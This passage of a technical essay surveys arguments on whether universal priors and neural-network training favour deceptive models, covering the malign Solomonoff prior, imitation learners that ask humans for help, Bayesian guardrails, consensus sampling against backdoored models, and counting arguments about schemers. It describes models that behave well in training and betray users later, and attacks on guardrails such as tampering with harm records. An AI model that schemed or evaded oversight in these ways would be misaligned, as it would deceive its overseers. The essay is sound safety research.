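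If the malign hypotheses together had as much weight as the intended one, the chance of deception could be 50%, which is far too high. To reduce it to one in a million, the intended hypothesis must have a million times the weight of all malign ones combined, an advantage of about 20 bits. Limiting the number of errors is also not enough. The theorem for universal priors limits wrong predictions to a multiple of the true sequence's description length. If that length is a trillion bits, the limit is a trillion errors or more, and the theorem doesn't limit how much harm each one does.

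### The dispute over ε/w

The intended weight $w$ is tiny on any realistic estimate. Christiano thought that the correct hypothesis about a human probably has a prior weight below $2^{-10^{14}}$. The odds depend on $\varepsilon/w$, the ratio of the malign mass to the intended weight, and Christiano assigned a significant probability to this ratio being $2^{100}$ or more. For some of the proposed learners, the number of queries required grows in proportion to this ratio. At a billion queries a second, $2^{100}$ queries would take about 40 trillion years.

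If models are a trillion bits long, 100 bits is one part in 10 billion. Christiano argues that it would be surprising if the shortest intended model and the shortest effective deceptive model were that close in length, unless skills and values were very cleanly separated. In that case, the two models could share nearly all of their description and differ only in a short part that specifies the goal. Otherwise, either model could be far longer than the other. For example, if the intended model were only 0.01% longer, it would need 100 million extra bits.

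Cohen expected the difference to favour the intended model. A deceptive model has to compute the truth to predict well, and it also has to compute when and how to betray its users. The part that computes the truth, used as a model on its own, should therefore be simpler than the whole.

Christiano answered that a part of a program can take more bits to describe than the whole. A program of a few dozen characters can count upwards from 1 and eventually produce every 1,000-digit number, though a typical such number takes about 3,300 bits to write down. A short program can likewise find a good predictor by search and then use it, and a direct description of that predictor may be longer than the program. In Christiano's example, the intended model simulates a human, while a rival runs another program that outputs the simulation. The rival can be shorter because descriptions of humans are compressible.

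One response is to use the rival's method of compression without its goal. Christiano considered this the heart of the problem. If it could always be done, the simplest model would be honest, and developers could use it without any further solution to inner alignment. Cohen replied that this was the most likely case, and that work on inner alignment was meant for the possibility that it was false. Christiano thought it clearly false for a predictor with unlimited computation, and probably false for smaller models too.

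Cohen also questioned whether a large ratio always means the learner needs many questions. If a single deceptive model has $n$ times the weight of the truth, the learner needs only one question to expose it when it misbehaves, not $n$. Christiano replied that if a deceptive model is 100 bits shorter than the intended one, there should be about $2^{100}$ deceptive models that are still shorter than the intended one, because the short description can be padded with arbitrary bits. Cohen was not sure that padding adds no overhead. Whether it does affects the number of questions, but the chance of drawing a malign model from the posterior depends only on the total weight of the malign models.

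Hubinger gave a simple model in which the deceptive version is shorter. Suppose that both models consist of the same planner and differ only in the goal $U$ that they plan for. Then

$$K(h)-K(h')\approx K(U_{\text{intended}})-K(U_{\text{deceptive}}).$$

The deceptive model can have almost any goal, because good behaviour in training helps it achieve that goal later. The intended model has to contain a full description of what its developers want, which is likely to be complicated.

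Cohen and Hutter reply in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that this comparison leaves out the beliefs a deceptive model must hold: that it runs on a machine on Earth, that its outputs during training change its parameters, and that its later outputs will affect the world. A planner used only to help predict a human's next action needs none of these beliefs. It can treat the computation as its whole world, which ends once the prediction is made.

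If the intended goal takes 100 bits more to describe than the deceptive one, and the deceptive model's additional beliefs take 150, the intended model is 50 bits shorter. If those beliefs take only 50 bits, it is 50 bits longer. These figures are invented, but the odds they imply differ by a factor of $2^{100}$. Cohen and Hutter also limit their claim to systems that imitate humans, and consider agents that plan over the long term much more dangerous. Reinforcement learning on long tasks may give a model much of what deception requires, because a persistent picture of the world and of its own place in it is useful for ordinary work on those tasks.

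### Whether a simplicity prior favours manipulation

Christiano proposed a stranger reason to doubt that simple hypotheses are safe in 2016, and Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets it out in detail. The Solomonoff prior depends only on a program's length, not its running time, so a program that simulates an entire universe can count as simple.

Suppose somebody uses this prior to predict what a person will type. One program might simulate the person. Another might simulate our universe and find the person in it. A third might simulate a different, simpler universe in which intelligent beings evolve, simulate our universe, and output what the person types. If the beings want to influence our world, they have a reason to predict correctly for a long time and then give a false prediction when somebody is about to base an important decision on it.

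Xu shows that the indirect route can be the shortest by imagining a version of Python in which every character of code has to appear ten times in a row. The shortest way to write most programs in this language is to use a single instruction that runs a piece of text as ordinary Python. Any safety features of the outer language would then give no protection, because nearly all short programs would bypass them.

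Xu estimates how many bytes it takes to specify the additional universe, starting from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a fixed rule. The rule takes between 6 and 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for a way of reading the output. With the shortest version of the rule, the total is about 16 bytes, and Xu gives a cautious range of 10 to 1,000. The observations that lead up to an important decision might take a million bytes to specify, so the additional universe adds little by comparison.

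The beings may also save bits by concentrating on worlds they can influence. Xu guesses that one decision in a thousand is important enough, and that between one world in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that favours the beings' own universe. Ignoring the rest could gain them a factor of $10^9$ to $10^{12}$, or 30 to 40 bits. These figures are guesses, but the argument needs only small differences of this kind.

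Xu disputes the objection that a predictor that turns malign after a million correct predictions must have a longer program than one that stays correct. In Xu's argument, nobody has to write the change of behaviour into the program, because the program specifies only a simple universe and the beings in it work out for themselves when to lie.

Cohen and Hutter offer a better objection. The beings don't know which world they need to imitate, so they have to pick one at random from the important and exploitable ones. But a predictor could include the hypothesis that its data come directly from a random important and exploitable world. This hypothesis gets the same 30 to 40 bits without having to describe the beings, so it would outweigh the malign one unless "important and exploitable" takes more bits to define directly than to obtain from the behaviour of evolved beings.

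In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth takes the argument more seriously than he once did. Solomonoff induction does not assume that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts, so its prior does not favor observations from a robot's camera over observations from the inside of a star. The malign hypothesis, that beings in another universe are simulating the observations, can specify the camera in few bits because those beings would only simulate places where somebody makes decisions. But the argument also requires the other universe to be simple and to produce intelligent life fairly early, and its inhabitants to have plenty of computing power and care about influencing other universes. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

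*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* also points out that no algorithm can compute the Solomonoff prior, so, strictly speaking, beings inside a program can neither use it nor simulate anyone who does. This objection would matter less if, as David Matolcsi (2024) argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, the argument that the prior is malign doesn't depend much on Solomonoff induction.

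The literal scenario seems remote from neural networks, which do a limited amount of computation for each prediction and can't simulate a universe. But Xu's answer about the change of behaviour might carry over. If the shortest way to predict well is to specify something that reasons towards a goal, a preference for short descriptions does not penalize its eventual betrayal.

### Proposals to repair the prior

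Kosoy accepted that a simulation hypothesis can save bits on the "bridge rules", which connect the state of the world to the data the predictor receives, but sketched a prior that removes this advantage. The prior generates a hypothesis as follows.

1. Draw a program from the Solomonoff prior, to serve as the physics.
2. Draw a number $m$ from a simple distribution with a high average.
3. Build a random finite automaton with $m$ states. (A finite automaton is a machine that reads symbols one at a time and has a fixed amount of memory.)
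4. Pass the program's output through the automaton.

The automaton is the bridge rule. Every hypothesis gets a generous complexity allowance for it, so a hypothesis no longer gains much by containing beings who supply a simple one.

Christiano saw a possible loophole in which the physics could be a giant universe that runs every possible computation, and the automaton could use its free allowance to pick out the one the attacker wants. Kosoy replied that this would carry a very large penalty in probability. A program of $k$ bits has a weight of about $2^{-k}$, while a random automaton with $m$ states contains a particular piece of $k$ states with probability only about $m^{-k}$. For $k=100$ and $m=1{,}000$, these values are $2^{-100}$ and about $2^{-997}$.

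As Kosoy noted, the repaired prior differs from the original only by a constant factor, but the malign hypotheses' advantage is also only a constant factor. The standard theorems about universal priors disregard such factors because they stop affecting predictions once there is enough data. The factor $2^{100}$ is one of these constants, but it still matters between two hypotheses that agree on all the data, however much data there is.

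Christiano feared that an attacker could exploit any remaining flaw in the prior, such as an odd choice of programming language. Kosoy thought most flaws would do little harm, because they would raise or lower ε and $w$ together. A bias towards some kind of universe would favour attackers who evolved in such universes, but those attackers would tend to share the bias and target similar universes rather than ours.

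Christiano preferred to make the predictor reason as well as any attacker inside its hypotheses, rather than try to find every flaw in advance. For example, if an attacker could notice that some decisions matter more than others, the predictor should notice this too and take it into account. Christiano did not know how to write such an algorithm. Kosoy had several ideas for one but described them as nowhere near a solution.

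## How to build a learner whose safety rests on its prior

A learner can tolerate malign hypotheses in its prior if it acts only where its leading hypotheses agree and asks a human where they don't. A deceptive hypothesis must differ from the intended one wherever it would cause harm, so the learner asks there instead of acting. Theorems about such learners hold for any sequence of situations and don't require a fixed test distribution. Their guarantees rely on the prior as a belief about which hypothesis is true, so they can fail if the prior gives the true hypothesis less than some known weight $w$.

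### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes a learner that imitates a human. Each of its hypotheses is a model of that human that assigns a probability to every possible next action. At each step, the learner does the following.

1. It updates the weight of every model according to how well the model predicted the actions that the human has chosen so far.
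2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps a model if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any kept model gives, and it takes the action with that probability.
4. These probabilities usually sum to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it asks the human to choose the action.

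Suppose there are two actions and two kept models. One model gives the actions probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the other gives 60% and 40%. The imitator takes the first action with probability 60% and the second with probability 30%, and asks the human the remaining 10% of the time. If any kept model gives a disastrous action zero probability, the imitator never takes it on its own.

So as long as the true model is among those kept, the imitator is never more likely than the human to choose a given action by itself. If it asks the human with probability $\theta$, the human may then choose the same action, so the action's total probability is at most $1+\theta$ times its probability if the human acted alone.

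The true model could drop out if the human behaved as other models predicted, but this is unlikely. The inverse of the true model's weight starts at $1/w$ and never rises on average. By a version of Markov's inequality that covers all steps at once, the chance that it ever reaches $1/(\eta w)$ is at most $\eta$. So if we set $\alpha=\eta w$, then with probability at least $1-\eta$ the true model's weight always stays above $\alpha$ and, since all the weights sum to 1, the model passes the test in step 2 every time.

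This is why the prior has to be right. The developer must set $\alpha$ well below $w$, and Cohen and colleagues say they can offer no general guidance on estimating $w$. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Koen Holtman gives an example of what can go wrong. There are 10 billion models with equal prior weight, of which one is true and the rest would all try to kill the human at the same moment. Until then, they all fit the data equally well. With $\alpha=10^{-4}$, the imitator keeps only 10,000 of them, probably not including the true one, and the attack succeeds. With $\alpha$ below one in 10 billion, it keeps them all and asks the human in time.

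The imitator would be useless if it asked at every step. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and $|A|$ is the number of possible actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\right]\le s,\qquad s=\frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

The sum is finite, so the imitator must ask less and less often, although it may never stop. With $\alpha=\eta w$, the limit $s$ is roughly $24|A|/(\eta^3w^4)$, so halving $w$ makes $s$ 16 times as large. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence on $w$ a weakness and don't know whether a better proof could improve it.

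Another theorem covers rare events. Let $p$ be the probability of some event within the first $t$ steps if the human chooses every action. Assume that the environment responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it. With the imitator in control, the probability that the event happens while the true model is always kept is at most

$$\frac{t^2s}{\left(\ln\frac{t^2s}{27p}-3\ln\ln\left(1+\frac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^3}.$$

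This limit approaches zero as $p$ does, though very slowly. The event can be anything, so nobody has to define harm in advance. Cohen and colleagues argue that such a limit suits catastrophes better than a bound on average loss. People may have an excellent reason to keep the probability of some event below one in a billion, and an imitator that raised it to 1% could do enormous damage.

### The travel agency experiment

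Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator in a simulated travel agency, where it recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation specifies four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. The human expert includes each feature with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. The imitator must learn twelve of these probabilities, so there are $3^{12}=531{,}441$ possible models. A client quits if the recommendations so far are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of probabilities as under the ones the client wants.

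In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked the expert for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. Clients request a recommendation in three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator needed help with about 4% of requests. After 1,000 steps in one run, the models it had kept assigned probabilities from 11% to 44% to one combination of features, and the imitator used the lowest, 11%.

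The theorems' guarantees are far weaker than the experiment's results. If the models have equal prior weight, the experiment's setting of $\alpha=10^{-14}$ gives a limit $s$ of about $2\times10^{50}$, which would allow the imitator to ask at every one of the first $10^{50}$ steps. Over the length of one run, the limit on the probability of a rare event falls below 100% only if $p$ is less than about one in $10^{10^{19}}$. The theorems therefore establish that the probabilities eventually behave well, but their limits are too loose to be useful even for this small problem.

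The experiment was also easy in an important respect. The model class included the true model by design, and the wrong models could be detected from their ordinary recommendations. None of them imitated the expert perfectly until an opportunity arose to act differently.

### Kosoy's query rule

Paul Christiano described a case in which any safe learner has to ask about $1/w$ questions. Suppose there are $N$ equally weighted hypotheses, one true and the others bad, and $N$ decisions that could each be catastrophic. On one unknown decision, all the bad hypotheses recommend the same disastrous action. On each of the other decisions, a different bad hypothesis disagrees with the rest. So on every decision, one hypothesis disagrees with all the others, and the learner has to ask because it can't tell whether that hypothesis is the true one.

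Cohen thought this arrangement very unrealistic, because ordinary observations would refute most wrong hypotheses early and in large groups. Cohen and colleagues make a similar point in their paper, where they suggest an initial period in which the human chooses every action. If half the models confidently predict one action and half another, a single observation nearly doubles the true model's weight. But these early observations do not help against hypotheses that deliberately predict everything correctly until they attack.

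Vanessa Kosoy's rule uses an additional assumption to reduce the number of questions. Suppose that each decision has two answers, 0 and 1, and that every hypothesis predicts one of them with certainty. The true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least $w$, so the learner starts by discarding every hypothesis with less weight. The malign hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most $\varepsilon$. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the total prior weights of the hypotheses that have made no mistakes so far and predict 0 and 1, respectively.

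- If $p_0>p_1+\varepsilon$ or $p_1=0$, answer 0.
- If $p_1>p_0+\varepsilon$ or $p_0=0$, answer 1.
- Otherwise, ask the human.

If one side leads by more than $\varepsilon$, it would still lead if the learner removed every malign hypothesis, so the rule gives the same answer as a predictor without malign hypotheses. Kosoy assumes that predictor is safe. If all the remaining hypotheses agree, the true one agrees too.

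The learner asks a question only if the weights of the two sides differ by at most $\varepsilon$. If the total remaining weight is $m$, each side has at least $(m-\varepsilon)/2$, so the human's answer eliminates at least that much. This is nearly half of $m$ while $m$ is much larger than $\varepsilon$, so about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ questions bring $m$ down to around $\varepsilon$.

After that, a majority is no longer reliable, because all the hypotheses on the larger side might be malign. The learner has to ask unless the hypotheses are unanimous, and an answer may eliminate only one of them. Each weighs at least $w$, so once $m$ is below $2\varepsilon$, fewer than $2\varepsilon/w$ of them remain. The total number of questions is therefore of the order of

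$$\log\frac1\varepsilon+\frac{\varepsilon}{w}.$$

For example, if $w=2^{-40}$ and $\varepsilon=2^{-30}$, the learner needs a few dozen questions to bring the weight down, then at most about 2,000 more. If $\varepsilon$ were smaller than $w$, it would need no further questions after bringing the weight down, since only the true hypothesis would be left. If $\varepsilon/w$ were $2^{100}$, it might need $10^{30}$ more.

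The logarithm can also be large. With Christiano's estimate that $w$ is below $2^{-10^{14}}$, it is about $10^{14}$ unless malign hypotheses make up far more of the prior than the true one does. Asking $10^{14}$ questions at one per second would take about three million years. Recordings of the person's past behaviour could replace some of these questions, but they can't eliminate malign hypotheses that predict this behaviour correctly and only go wrong later.

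Christiano accepted the analysis for humans who always give the same answer in the same situation. For less predictable humans, he expected the number of questions to grow as $(\varepsilon/w)^2$, because a malign hypothesis could shift probabilities slightly instead of making an obvious error.

They also disagreed about how many questions malign hypotheses would cause. Cohen expected many of them to attack at the same especially valuable moments, because a hypothesis gains nothing for itself by choosing a worse moment just to use up the human's patience. One answer would then eliminate them all. Christiano replied that if the human will answer only a billion questions and there are a billion competent attackers, they should be able to do at least as much harm as the billionth-best opportunity allows. Cohen answered that the disagreement itself triggers the question, so no attack can succeed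 while the true model is kept. The attackers' best chance would be that the operators tired of answering and raised $\alpha$.

### A guardrail based on the most cautious theory

An imitator can't do much better than the person it imitates. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning to a guardrail that can block the actions of any other agent. Each of the guardrail's hypotheses is a theory $\tau$ about the world, which predicts the observations and gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm.

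They compare the theories to a committee of experts, one of whom is right. If nobody knows which one, the highest estimate of harm on the committee is a safe upper limit. To avoid blocking everything, the guardrail consults only theories that are plausible enough, which it selects with the same test as the imitator. Let $T_\alpha$ be the set of theories that pass, $\tau^*$ the true theory, $w$ its prior weight and $D_t$ the data up to step $t$. If $\alpha<\eta w$, then with probability at least $1-\eta$, every proposed action $x$ at every step satisfies

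$$P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau^*,D_t)\le\max_{\tau\in T_\alpha}P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau,D_t).$$

As with the imitator, the true theory passes the test at every step with probability at least $1-\eta$. When it does, the maximum is at least as high as the true theory's estimate. The data do not have to be i.i.d., which matters because an agent's actions change what it observes later.

If the data are i.i.d. and the theories are all distinct, then with enough data the guardrail needs to consult only the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and estimated harm. That result doesn't specify how much data is enough. Both results assume that the true theory is in the class and that the guardrail can compute the posterior exactly.

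Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a slot machine with ten levers. Each lever's average payout depends on ten of its known features and ten hidden bits, which have 1,024 possible settings. The machine explodes if a single payout exceeds a threshold, so the most profitable levers are the most dangerous. An agent that tends to choose profitable levers plays for up to 25 rounds, and the guardrail forbids any lever whose estimated risk of explosion is above a chosen limit.

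Across 10,000 games for each setting, the guardrail rejected almost every lever when $\alpha$ was very small, so there were few explosions but the agent earned little. With $\alpha$ near 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. Between these extremes, it performed sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than a simpler guardrail that averaged the risk over all theories. Since $w$ is about 1/1,024, the theorem gives no guarantee unless $\alpha$ is below about 0.001, and a guarantee that holds 95% of the time requires an $\alpha$ below 0.00005. The guarantee therefore applies only where the guardrail is most cautious. The first open question Bengio and colleagues list is how to limit this excess caution.

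The guardrail also needs data about harm, but correct records can't distinguish a theory that predicts when harm occurs from one that predicts when somebody records harm. Both theories fit such records equally well, so more data doesn't change their relative weights. If $\alpha$ is small enough, the guardrail keeps both theories. If the first theory also counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt at tampering. If an attempt succeeded, later records would increase the relative weight of the wrong theory.

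### The true hypothesis has to be in the class

Each of these guarantees assumes realizability, which means that one of the hypotheses is exactly right. Cohen and colleagues concede that this assumption is often unrealistic, because a computer model of a person will never match the person perfectly.

If none of the learner's hypotheses is true, the argument that protects the true hypothesis's weight no longer applies. Suppose the best harmless model of the human predicts worse than some malign model by an average of 0.01 bits per step. After 10,000 steps it is 100 bits behind, so its weight relative to the malign model has fallen by a factor of $2^{100}$. The harmless model would eventually drop out, whatever fixed value of $\alpha$ the developer chose.

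Cohen replies that imitation at least makes the assumption easier to satisfy. A predictor of the whole world would have to model the computer it runs on, whereas an imitator only has to be larger than the human. Cohen and colleagues also think it plausible that if the best available approximation of the human rarely causes some bad event, the imitator will rarely cause it either, but they have not proved this. Kosoy hoped to replace complete hypotheses with partial ones, which describe only the parts of the world the learner has enough computing power to model.

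Bengio and colleagues note that with i.i.d. data, the posterior converges to the theories closest to the truth even if none of them is true. But closeness here depends on how well a theory predicts the observations, and a theory could predict nearly all of them well while being wrong about a rare kind of harm.

### Running many hypotheses at once

The learners also need a lot of computation. A model ranked $n$th weighs at most $1/n$ of the combined weight of the first $n$ models, so the imitator keeps at most $1/\alpha$ models. That limit is manageable only if $w$ is large. Christiano thought that efficient learning algorithms would mostly run one hypothesis, in which case a consensus rule could multiply the computation needed for each prediction by $\varepsilon/w$. Running malign hypotheses may also be risky in itself. Kosoy pointed out that one might attack through the physical side effects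 of its computation, such as the computer's power use, and checking its output would not prevent this.

Developers currently train a single network by gradient descent, which doesn't produce a list of the next-best hypotheses. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points, or adding noise to the training, and checking whether the results agree. Evan Hubinger replied that networks from the same training process tend to behave very similarly, so they may all make the same mistake. Vlad Mikulik shared this worry and thought such an ensemble might contain nothing resembling the true model. Cohen agreed and claimed a solution only for idealized Bayesian reasoning.

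*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) avoids the long list by combining a few existing models. The method assumes that at least $s$ of the $k$ models are safe, though nobody has to know which, and it needs no prior or posterior. Each round has two steps.

1. Pick one of the models at random and let it generate an output $y$.
2. Compute the probability that each model gives to $y$. Accept $y$ with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest of these, divided by the average of all $k$.

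If no output is accepted after $R$ rounds, the method gives no answer. In any one round, the chance of returning $y$ equals the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities that the models assign to $y$, which can't exceed the average over the safe models. Over up to $R$ rounds, the probability of an unsafe output is therefore at most $R$ times the average probability that the safest $s$ models produce one.

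Suppose one of three models is malicious and always writes the same program, which has a hidden flaw. Each of the two safe models would write that program once in a billion times. With $s=2$, the method accepts the program with probability about 3 in a billion. Nobody has to recognise the flaw, which may be impossible to detect from the program alone.

The method needs the safe models to agree often on which outputs are likely. The overlap between two models is the sum, over all outputs, of the lower of their two probabilities. With three models, two of them safe, and an overlap of 0.2 between the safe two, the chance of getting no answer after $R$ rounds is at most $0.9^R$. Reducing this bound below 10% takes 22 rounds, which could make an unsafe output 22 times as likely as under the safe models. For long texts, the overlap can be tiny even between harmless models, and the method would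 then almost never answer.

Kalai and colleagues tried the method on 30 image-generation prompts. Two sources produced ordinary images, and a third hid a fictitious credit card number in its images. The method never returned an image with a hidden number. It gave no answer for 37% of the prompts with one round, and answered all of them with four. With only 30 prompts, the 95% upper limit on the rate of hidden numbers is 12%. The two ordinary sources also overlapped completely because they used the same image generator, whereas independently developed models would not overlap completely. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that uses the record of failed rounds to identify models unsafe for a particular task.

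Consensus sampling is well suited to guarding against a backdoor planted in one model, but less suited to guarding against deception that arises from ordinary training. If most of the models learned to deceive in the same way, they would agree on the harmful output.

### A bound for a single trained network

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses the objection that training returns only one model. It proposes a "Scientist AI", a network trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior over statements about the world. The network's training data distinguish a claim from the fact that somebody made it, so the network can learn from people's statements without learning to make them. Training never rewards it for the effects its predictions have once people use them. The network also acts as its own guardrail by estimating the harm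 releasing an answer would cause.

If training succeeded perfectly, the network would equal the posterior. The theorem concerns imperfect networks. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of some specified harm by more than a chosen amount. The theorem groups all possible predictors by their training loss and uses two quantities. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when the network's parameters are still random, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ limits how much training can increase that share. Then

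$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor})\le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

For example, if dangerous predictors make up at most one in a trillion of any group and training makes them at most 1,000 times more common, the probability that training produces one is at most one in a billion. The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the safety claim depends on whether both factors are small.

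The argument for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. Suppose a harmful plan succeeds only if the network underestimates the danger in 100 separate queries. If each error had an independent 10% chance, the chance of all 100 would be $10^{-100}$. But a network with a hidden goal would not make independent errors, since the same goal could produce all 100.

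Bengio, Richardson and colleagues reply that a random network is very unlikely to have such a goal, and that nothing in training directly favours one, because training never rewards the consequences. They acknowledge that training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident, through some feature that also lowers the loss. This would happen if reasoning towards goals were an efficient way to predict, which is what people who think simplicity priors are malign worry about. Their theorem assumes that any such effect is limited. They also say that the formal requirement on training is hard to verify from a network's behaviour, and that a hidden optimizer in its weights remains a concern.

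### The human has to be available and reliable

A learner that asks for help needs somebody who can answer in time. For example, a driver who has to take over a car within a second may do worse than one who was already driving. A malign hypothesis can also influence when the learner asks, because its disagreement with other hypotheses triggers the question. If its prediction turns out to be wrong, that counts against it. Kosoy's rule assumes that asking is always safe, an assumption Kosoy said people should question. Christiano worried that many systems might stop and wait for help at the same time.

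A basic reason to involve a human is that an agent can't always learn safely by trial and error. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two untried actions leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. An agent with no other information can't find out which is which without risking a permanent mistake.

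Plaut and colleagues' agent asks a mentor whenever a situation is too unlike those it has asked about before. It needs a measure of similarity and the assumption that what it learns in one situation also applies in similar ones, but it needs no posterior over hypotheses. They prove that the agent's average shortfall compared with the mentor and the frequency of its questions both approach zero. The guaranteed progress can be extremely slow, because their upper bound on the total shortfall grows with time $T$ as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With 10 dimensions, reducing the bound on the average shortfall by a factor of 100 takes $10^{44}$ times as many steps.

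The mentor does not have to be perfect. Plaut and colleagues' agent aims only to match its mentor, including its mistakes. In 2019, Kosoy showed that an agent can eventually do better than its mentor, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. That result assumes a finite number of hypotheses and situations.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent decline to act instead. Its algorithm explores only where it can guarantee that a mistake would not be catastrophic, which in practice limits it to inputs that are not too unfamiliar. The paper also proves that if every input is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to find out where acting would be worthwhile.

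## How to estimate whether training favours deceptive models

Ordinary training returns a single network that never requests help, so a safety claim about it depends on how likely training was to produce a deceptive one. We again need to estimate $\varepsilon/w$, now under a prior that describes training itself, and the target is still an advantage of about 20 bits for the intended model. Some people have argued about this ratio from general principles, and others have tried to measure how training distributes probability over models.

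### Counting possible goals

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether training would produce "schemers", deceptive models that seek high reward in training to gain power later. A schemer has to know that it is in training, care about what happens after the episode ends, and conclude that earning reward now will help it then.

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. To earn a high reward without scheming, the model must have gold coins, reward itself, or something that nearly always goes with them as its goal. A schemer's goal could be paperclips, staples or happiness, since any of these could give it a reason to collect coins for now. Far more goals lead to high reward through scheming than without it. According to the "strict" counting argument, training will therefore probably select a schemer, other things being equal.

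Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the counting argument, because training might favour non-schemers even if there are fewer of them. In this version, there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so scheming deserves substantial probability unless somebody can explain why training would avoid it. Carlsmith put the probability at about 25% for advanced, goal-directed models trained with 2023 methods, and called this a gut estimate.

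Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning wrongly predicts overfitting. They describe a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions fit all the examples. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers for nearly all the other pairs, yet the trained network does well on new sums. Larger networks can represent more of these bad functions, but they usually generalize better.

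Some networks fit the training data but fail elsewhere. Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced such networks by rewarding them for mistakes on a separate set of examples. These "poisoned" networks were nearly perfect on the training data but got less than 53% of the test data right, compared with 50% for guessing. Ordinary training reached 98.5% test accuracy, although many poisoned networks lay close to its solution in parameter space.

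Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to all possibilities when there is no reason to favour any. The resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The probability is 1/3 if you pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you pick a random point along a radius as its midpoint, and 1/4 if you pick the midpoint at random from the whole disc. Similarly, a "random model" is not well defined until someone specifies how to sample it.

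Carlsmith replied with a different analogy. Bob lives in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If that is all we know, Bob probably ate at a Chinese restaurant. Suppose we then learn that Bob went golfing last week, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. We learn from this that Bob likes golf, but little about which restaurant he chose. Likewise, the fact that networks don't overfit is evidence against scheming only if its cause also works against schemers. The most obvious candidate is a bias towards simplicity, and schemers might be simpler than non-schemers.

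I find no flaw in that reply as far as it goes, but it does not rescue any particular probability.

 

Belrose and Pope put the chance of spontaneous scheming at 0.1% or less, partly because of what is known about training. They argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would be poor at the chains of reasoning that scheming involves. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically at a subtle sign that it can succeed. These are the right kind of reasons, but neither is quantified, and the first is weaker for models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

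### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger objected that the overfitting example counts functions when it should count programs. Many programs compute the same function. If a program of $\ell$ bits marks its own end, then $2^{N-\ell}$ strings of $N$ bits begin with it, because the remaining $N-\ell$ bits can be anything.

In the addition example, a table of the 992 answers takes about 14,000 bits. If a program that really adds takes 1,000 bits, about $2^{13{,}000}$ times as many strings begin with that program as begin with the table, whatever code follows the table to handle other inputs. Counting programs therefore predicts that the network will generalize. It also amounts to using the code-based prior, so the counting argument becomes an argument about simplicity. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay called the counting and simplicity arguments two sides of the same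 coin.

Hubinger claims that a deceptive model's goal can be simpler to specify, but Carlsmith doubts that it is much simpler. Suppose a trillion-parameter model stores at least 10,000 concepts like honesty in at most 1% of its capacity. Honesty then takes up at most a millionth of the model. A capable model needs these concepts anyway to understand the world, so the only added complexity is in pointing its motivation at one of them.

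However, a number of bits that is negligible next to a trillion parameters can still affect the odds. Singling out one of 10,000 concepts takes about 13 bits. If only one concept is the intended goal and each of the others would make the model a schemer, schemers outnumber the intended model by 9,999 to 1. Carlsmith thinks the extra reasoning that scheming requires probably matters more than the simplicity of schemers' goals.

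Simplicity does seem to help with less capable models. Another commenter cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which a policy trained on a video game with the coin always at the right-hand edge learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this, although countless stranger rules would also have fit those episodes. But that policy was not capable of scheming, and a scheming model would also do well in the episodes where the coin had moved.

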